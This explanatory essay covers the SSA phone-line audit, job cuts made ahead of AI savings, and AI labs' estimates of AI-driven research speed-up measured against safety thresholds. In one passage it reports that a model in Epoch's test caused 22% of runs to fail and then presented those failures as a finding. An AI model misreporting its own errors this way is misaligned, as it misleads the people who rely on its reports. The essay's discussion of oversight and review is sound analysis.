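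*Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General that Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested, found that the agency's published phone figures were accurate and that service had improved. The phone line served 68 million callers in the year to September 2025, 65% more than the year before. The agency announced the result in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025).

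The whole increase came from automated calls, which rose from about 300,000 a month in the earlier year to 2.9 million a month in the later one. By subtraction, employees answered about 33 million calls in the later year, roughly 12% fewer than the 37 to 38 million they answered in the earlier one. Whether service improved as much as the total suggests depends on whether the automated calls helped callers. The automated agent answers 74 frequently asked questions, which can spare many people a wait. But only people who had spoken to an employee could take the survey in which 87% of callers said the agency had resolved their problem at the first contact.

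The monthly average for automated calls is probably too high as well. Until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response separately, so a caller who asked about two things was counted twice. In September, after the correction, automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. That is still five times the earlier monthly figure.

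The audit also lists how many employees were available to answer the line:

| Month in 2025 | Callers served | Published average wait | Phone staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7.1 million | 29.7 minutes | 4,518 |
| May | 5.1 million | 11.6 minutes | 4,099 |
| June | 4.9 million | 13.3 minutes | 4,052 |
| July | 5.3 million | 7.5 minutes | 5,032 |
| September | 5.1 million | 7.0 minutes | 4,899 |

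From January to May the wait fell even though the agency had fewer people on the phones. A new phone system helped, but demand also dropped after a rush caused by a change in benefits law. The wait rose again in June. In July the agency moved about 1,000 employees from local offices to the phones, which increased phone staff by 24%, and the average wait fell by 44%. When phone staff are near capacity, adding people shortens the wait a great deal, for the same reason that a modest rise in code changes can overwhelm reviewers.

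The published wait understates what most callers experienced, because the agency counts anyone who immediately accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. In June, people who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes on average, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Over the year, callbacks took 109 minutes on average, and about 25 million calls ended without service. By September, these waits had also fallen, to 19 minutes on hold and about an hour for a callback.

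Part of the improvement came from taking staff time away from local offices. Government Executive's *SSA touts service improvements, but reassignments tell a different story* (2025) reports that the agency reassigned local office employees to the national phone line indefinitely and without notice. Their union called it "robbing Peter to pay Paul", while the agency said the new phone system made the move possible. Reassigned staff do no local work on the days they answer the national line. The inspector general did not audit the offices, so the measured gain leaves out any delays there. *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports that staff numbers fell by more than 10% in 40 states in the year to January 2026 and that some offices had to close. *A Diminished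 Social Security Work Force, and Its Customers, Feel the Strain* (2025), a *New York Times* article reprinted by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes people who went without payments for months.

In *Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage*, the advocacy group Social Security Works cites the *Washington Post* and objects that the inspector general changed the report after the agency had reviewed it. Auditors routinely let agencies comment on drafts, so this alone does not discredit the figures.

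Another automated system created work for the same shrinking offices. Since April 2025, people have had to prove their identity in person if the agency's software flags their request to change bank details as suspicious. The agency expected this to affect 5.8 million people and cost nearly $1.2 billion, mostly in staff time. That cost is about 15% of the payroll budget it requested for the following year.

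### From an estimate to an empty desk

Job cuts made before productivity gains appear usually begin with a calculation that looks reasonable. Suppose a team of 100 people, each costing $100,000 a year, spends half its time on tasks that suit an AI tool. The vendor says the tool cuts the time those tasks take by 40%. The finance department multiplies 50% by 40%, gets 20%, and takes $2 million out of next year's budget. The head of the team can meet that budget only by cutting 20 jobs.

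With the tool in use, checking and repairs use up half of the saving, so the work needs 90 people. The team has 80, so each person would have to do 12.5% more than before. Because the company cut the jobs first, its overestimate causes a backlog or, if people hurry, less thorough checking. Without the cut, it would have lost only the price of the software.

Cutting jobs before the gains arrive seems to be common. Tori Paulman of Gartner told *Computerworld* that more than half of the firm's large corporate clients had received a savings target to meet through AI, according to SmarterArticles. When the target is set in advance, companies make staffing decisions to meet it whether or not the tool delivers.

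Cutting jobs before measuring the real saving can look cheaper because the accounts leave out the work that goes undone. If the company had spent six months measuring first, it would have paid 20 people another $1 million. Dismissing them at once and rehiring ten later might cost a few hundred thousand dollars in severance and recruitment, but for six months nobody would do the work of ten people. That means longer waits in a call centre, and in quality control it could mean a faulty part in several hundred thousand cars, with the charge appearing years later in another department's budget.

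A company can't undo a layoff the way it can cancel most software at the end of the contract or after a pilot, because the people find other jobs and take unwritten knowledge with them. Ford took three years to assemble its veterans. People who return may ask for more money, as those in the SHL survey did. The employees who remained may have lost practice by then, as endoscopists might, and they have seen their colleagues laid off. Glassdoor's *Layoffs cast a long shadow*, which compares reviews with layoff records from 2021 to 2025, finds that workers' satisfaction is still lower more than two years after a layoff.

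Some reductions are easier to reverse. A manager can end a hiring freeze or return reassigned staff to their old jobs, although a long freeze leaves the company short of trained beginners. Software can be hard to remove once a company has rebuilt its processes around it. But a company that buys the tool, measures the net saving and only then decides whether to cut jobs keeps both choices open at the cost of a few months' pay.

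### Investors, rivals and vendors

Many executives feel they do not have those months. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that boards are pressing chief executives to show some value from their AI spending. One personnel executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruitment firm, says some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their leadership because those executives can't make the change. Christian earns money from such replacements, but the threat of being replaced would alone give an executive a reason to show results quickly.

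Companies can find productivity gains fastest in payroll, because they can report a smaller wage bill next quarter, whereas shorter cycle times or fewer defects may take years to reach the accounts. Ma argues that managers of listed companies cut staff for this reason.

Investors do not reliably reward companies for these layoffs. In Ma's data, the average share-price reaction to the layoff announcements was close to zero, and more than half of the announcements had a negative or near-zero reaction. One exception was the payments company Block, whose shares jumped. The Goldman analysis reportedly found that shares now fall by about 2% after a company presents layoffs as automation or restructuring. Managers may be responding to what they think investors want, or copying the few companies whose shares rose.

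Rivals add to the pressure even if their own gains are unproven. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, reported by TechSpot, 99% of executives expected AI to lead to layoffs within two years. A chief executive whose competitors all expect layoffs will find it hard to justify keeping every employee. Farley has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States, although Ford was hiring experienced engineers over the same period.

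The companies that sell AI and advice about it also benefit when customers adopt it quickly. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic named organizations' "natural resistance to change" as an obstacle to its growth. That may well be true, but some of the resistance is customers checking whether the product works. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Axios that almost every company needs a substantive transformation and called this a "massive creator of demand" for such firms.

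Public agencies answer to politicians rather than shareholders, and they have budgets to meet. Social Security commissioner Bisignano asked Congress for $600 million for new technology while staff numbers were falling. He also told lawmakers that he had redesigned the agency's statistics page to make waiting times less prominent, because seeing them might discourage people from calling.

Fear of liability works against this pressure. Banks are holding back from major changes because they worry about hackers, or about having to pay when an AI agent buys something a customer did not want. Hornby said companies stop when they think they could later be held responsible for such losses. When a customer, a patient or another department would bear the consequences of a mistake, the person deciding on job cuts has much less reason to wait.

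## AI companies measuring their own speed-up

AI companies also act on estimates of how much AI speeds up their staff, and for them these estimates are evidence about danger as well. If AI models do most of the work of building better models, each generation could arrive faster than the last, leaving people little time to find out what a new model can do before it helps build its successor. Leading AI companies have therefore published safety frameworks that set ability thresholds and call for stronger safeguards once a model crosses them.

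Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers models that could automate AI research. In early 2026, the company's practical test was whether a model could stand in for one of its entry-level researchers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "high" threshold at a model that helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. A model could reach the "critical" threshold by letting OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The speed-up for individuals can differ widely from the speed-up for the whole company, and most of the published evidence is about individuals.

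### What Anthropic's staff reported

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work with its coding agent. On average, staff estimated that they used Claude for 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that a year earlier the figures had been 28% and 20%.

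Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. If these shares refer to output, this extra work made up about 16% of everything they produced (0.59 × 0.27). If output rose from 100 to 150, the extra work accounts for 24 points, or nearly half the gain. Some of it, such as fixes for minor annoyances, may be worth little to the company.

The time savings varied widely. Some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude because they had to clean up or understand its code. The survey could not show how others used the time they saved.

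More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They mostly handed over tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented beginner might suggest, and thought only an experienced person would have seen the problem.

Some staff worried about losing this experience. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude may wear away the coding skills that people need to supervise it. Bainbridge described the same problem in factories. One engineer occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay in practice, while another admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if they were ever needed. Anthropic did not test anyone's skills in this study, but Shen and Tamkin later did in their trial.

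The survey was not anonymous, and respondents were judging their employer's product. About half had answered a post on internal channels, and the rest were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Anthropic acknowledges these limits and mentions METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains. It suggests that its own staff may do better because they avoid using Claude on the kinds of work that slowed METR's developers. But METR's developers were also free to work without AI, and they were still slower.

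### From individual output to the pace of research

Later estimates from Anthropic are much larger, but they measure different things:

| Period | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.5 times | Staff members' own productivity, on average |
| February 2026 | 2 times | Staff members' own productivity with Claude Opus 4.6 (median) |
| February 2026 | 1.15 to 1.2 times | The overall speed-up from coding models, according to chief executive Dario Amodei |
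| March 2026 | 4 times | Staff members' own output with Claude Mythos Preview (median) |
| April to June 2026 | 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |

The March figure comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, who compared their output with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the true gain was probably somewhat lower, and that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic still considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

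Outsiders disagree about what such numbers imply. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code means coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a literal fourfold gain would make Anthropic equally willing to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Redwood finds it unclear whether Anthropic meant that.

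The two estimates from February 2026 show how far individual output and overall pace can diverge. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers do not create more of it. A simple model of this is:

**speed-up of research = (speed-up of researchers)^w**

Here w is the weight of researchers' work relative to everything else research needs, which is held fixed. If staff really doubled their output and research sped up by 15% to 20%, w is between 0.20 and 0.26. With the same weight, a fourfold gain in output would speed up research by only 32% to 44%. The model is crude, and these results depend on both February estimates being accurate. One was a remark on a podcast, and the other came from people who may have overestimated their gains.

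Anthropic also tries to measure pace directly by combining its models' results on many tests into one index and checking whether the index is rising faster than before. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's system card (the safety document a company publishes with a model), the trend became 1.86 to 4.3 times steeper with Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the increase to human research and not to help from AI, but outsiders can't check this without knowing which advances came from people and which from AI. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, returned to the older trend, according to its own system card. That would fit a single breakthrough better than a lasting acceleration.

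Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The main reason it gave was that staff had used the model heavily and did not find it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. One of the 18 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

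By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated AI research as low. The company judged that the model was well below its human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". METR's outside tests supported this assessment. But staying on trend is reassuring only if the trend is safe, and Anthropic's staff had reported steep gains over the previous year.

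### Sixteen answers

In February 2026, Anthropic based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this survey in detail.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people would have produced the same result whether they each put the chance at 45% or at 1%.

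Five of the 16 staff at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. But people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied a higher risk. In the survey, Anthropic also told staff that it would help to rule the threshold in or out, and one table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see".

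METR also doubted that staff could judge such questions accurately, since developers in its own trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. The same error might have made the model look more capable in this survey, while the wording and the follow-up might have made it look less so, and no one knows which effect was larger.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use rather than on the survey. During those months, no one had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR published it without redactions.

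A second objection, from METR, is that AI could greatly accelerate progress without replacing researchers entirely, for example if it ran every experiment and people only chose the direction. By Amdahl's law, if choosing the direction takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does everything else almost instantly, the researcher's output could rise up to 20-fold. A model could do that and still fall short of a threshold that requires it to replace a person.

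### Testing models on a colleague's work

Epoch AI has tested more directly whether AI can replace workers. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

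Epoch judged the models' work by the standards it applies to its own staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean AI can do 65% of the job. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

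Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The lead grew by 17 points in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable, but no model met the standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work on analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

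This result is compatible with the gains Anthropic's staff reported, because Epoch's test measures what a model can do alone, and a researcher who corrects the model's mistakes can still work faster with it. Epoch now partly automates one kind of simple chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt. But the test is closer to Anthropic's threshold than a productivity survey is, since the test and the threshold both concern whether a model can take over a job. The test's weaknesses are that it covers few tasks and that Epoch's staff graded work that might one day replace their own.

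The November test also casts doubt on using an index of benchmark results to measure pace. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's own benchmark index but were 17 points apart on real work.

### A measure that does not depend on opinion

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that typically gives the right next word a probability of one in four has a "perplexity" of 4, and the loss is the logarithm of that number. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity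 As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) tested 13 models on code from OpenAI's own systems. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Unlike a survey, this measurement doesn't depend on anyone's memory or optimism, but it doesn't show the cause. More computing power, better methods devised by people and help from AI could each produce the same curve.

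Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss captures only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would give companies a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

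Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent growth in capabilities. This suggests that researchers who find algorithms faster could speed up progress a great deal, and that the weight w in the formula above may be too low. But Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests a lower weight. Neither staff surveys nor loss curves are enough to determine the right weight.

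Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three other measures: the share of the company's AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures from inside the company. The share of research done by AI relates more directly to the thresholds than loss does, but someone still has to decide how to count it.

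### Errors in both directions

If a company overestimates its speed-up, it may check its work less. Suppose a safety team needs eight weeks to test a model without AI, and managers allow two weeks because they believe AI makes the team four times as fast. If the team is really only twice as fast, it will finish half the tests before release. The same error could lead a company to employ too few human reviewers. Researchers have not yet observed these effects.

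The pressure to check less is already visible, though. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck. If engineers spent a tenth of their time on review in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code at the same pace would take eight tenths of their time. An AI reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat service, which makes it a useful addition to human review. The test does not show what would happen if people reviewed less, and Anthropic does not say that people are reviewing less.

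Staff also let the coding agent work longer on its own. Between February and August 2025, the longest chain of actions it took without human input grew from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. The models had improved in the meantime, so the increase does not show that staff trusted them too much.

An overestimate can also lead a company to introduce safeguards early, if managers think a model has crossed a threshold. The company would lose time and money, most of which it could recover. An underestimate is more dangerous, because a model might speed up research for months before the safeguards are in place. METR showed that the survey for Opus 4.6 was too weak to rule out an underestimate, but later evidence did not suggest that one had occurred. There is no documented case of a wrong estimate of speed-up causing a company to introduce safeguards too early or too late.

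A cautious company would use the lowest credible estimate of its speed-up when deciding how many reviewers and how much testing time it needs, and the highest when deciding whether a model is close to a threshold. Always rounding in the same direction would make one of these decisions less cautious.
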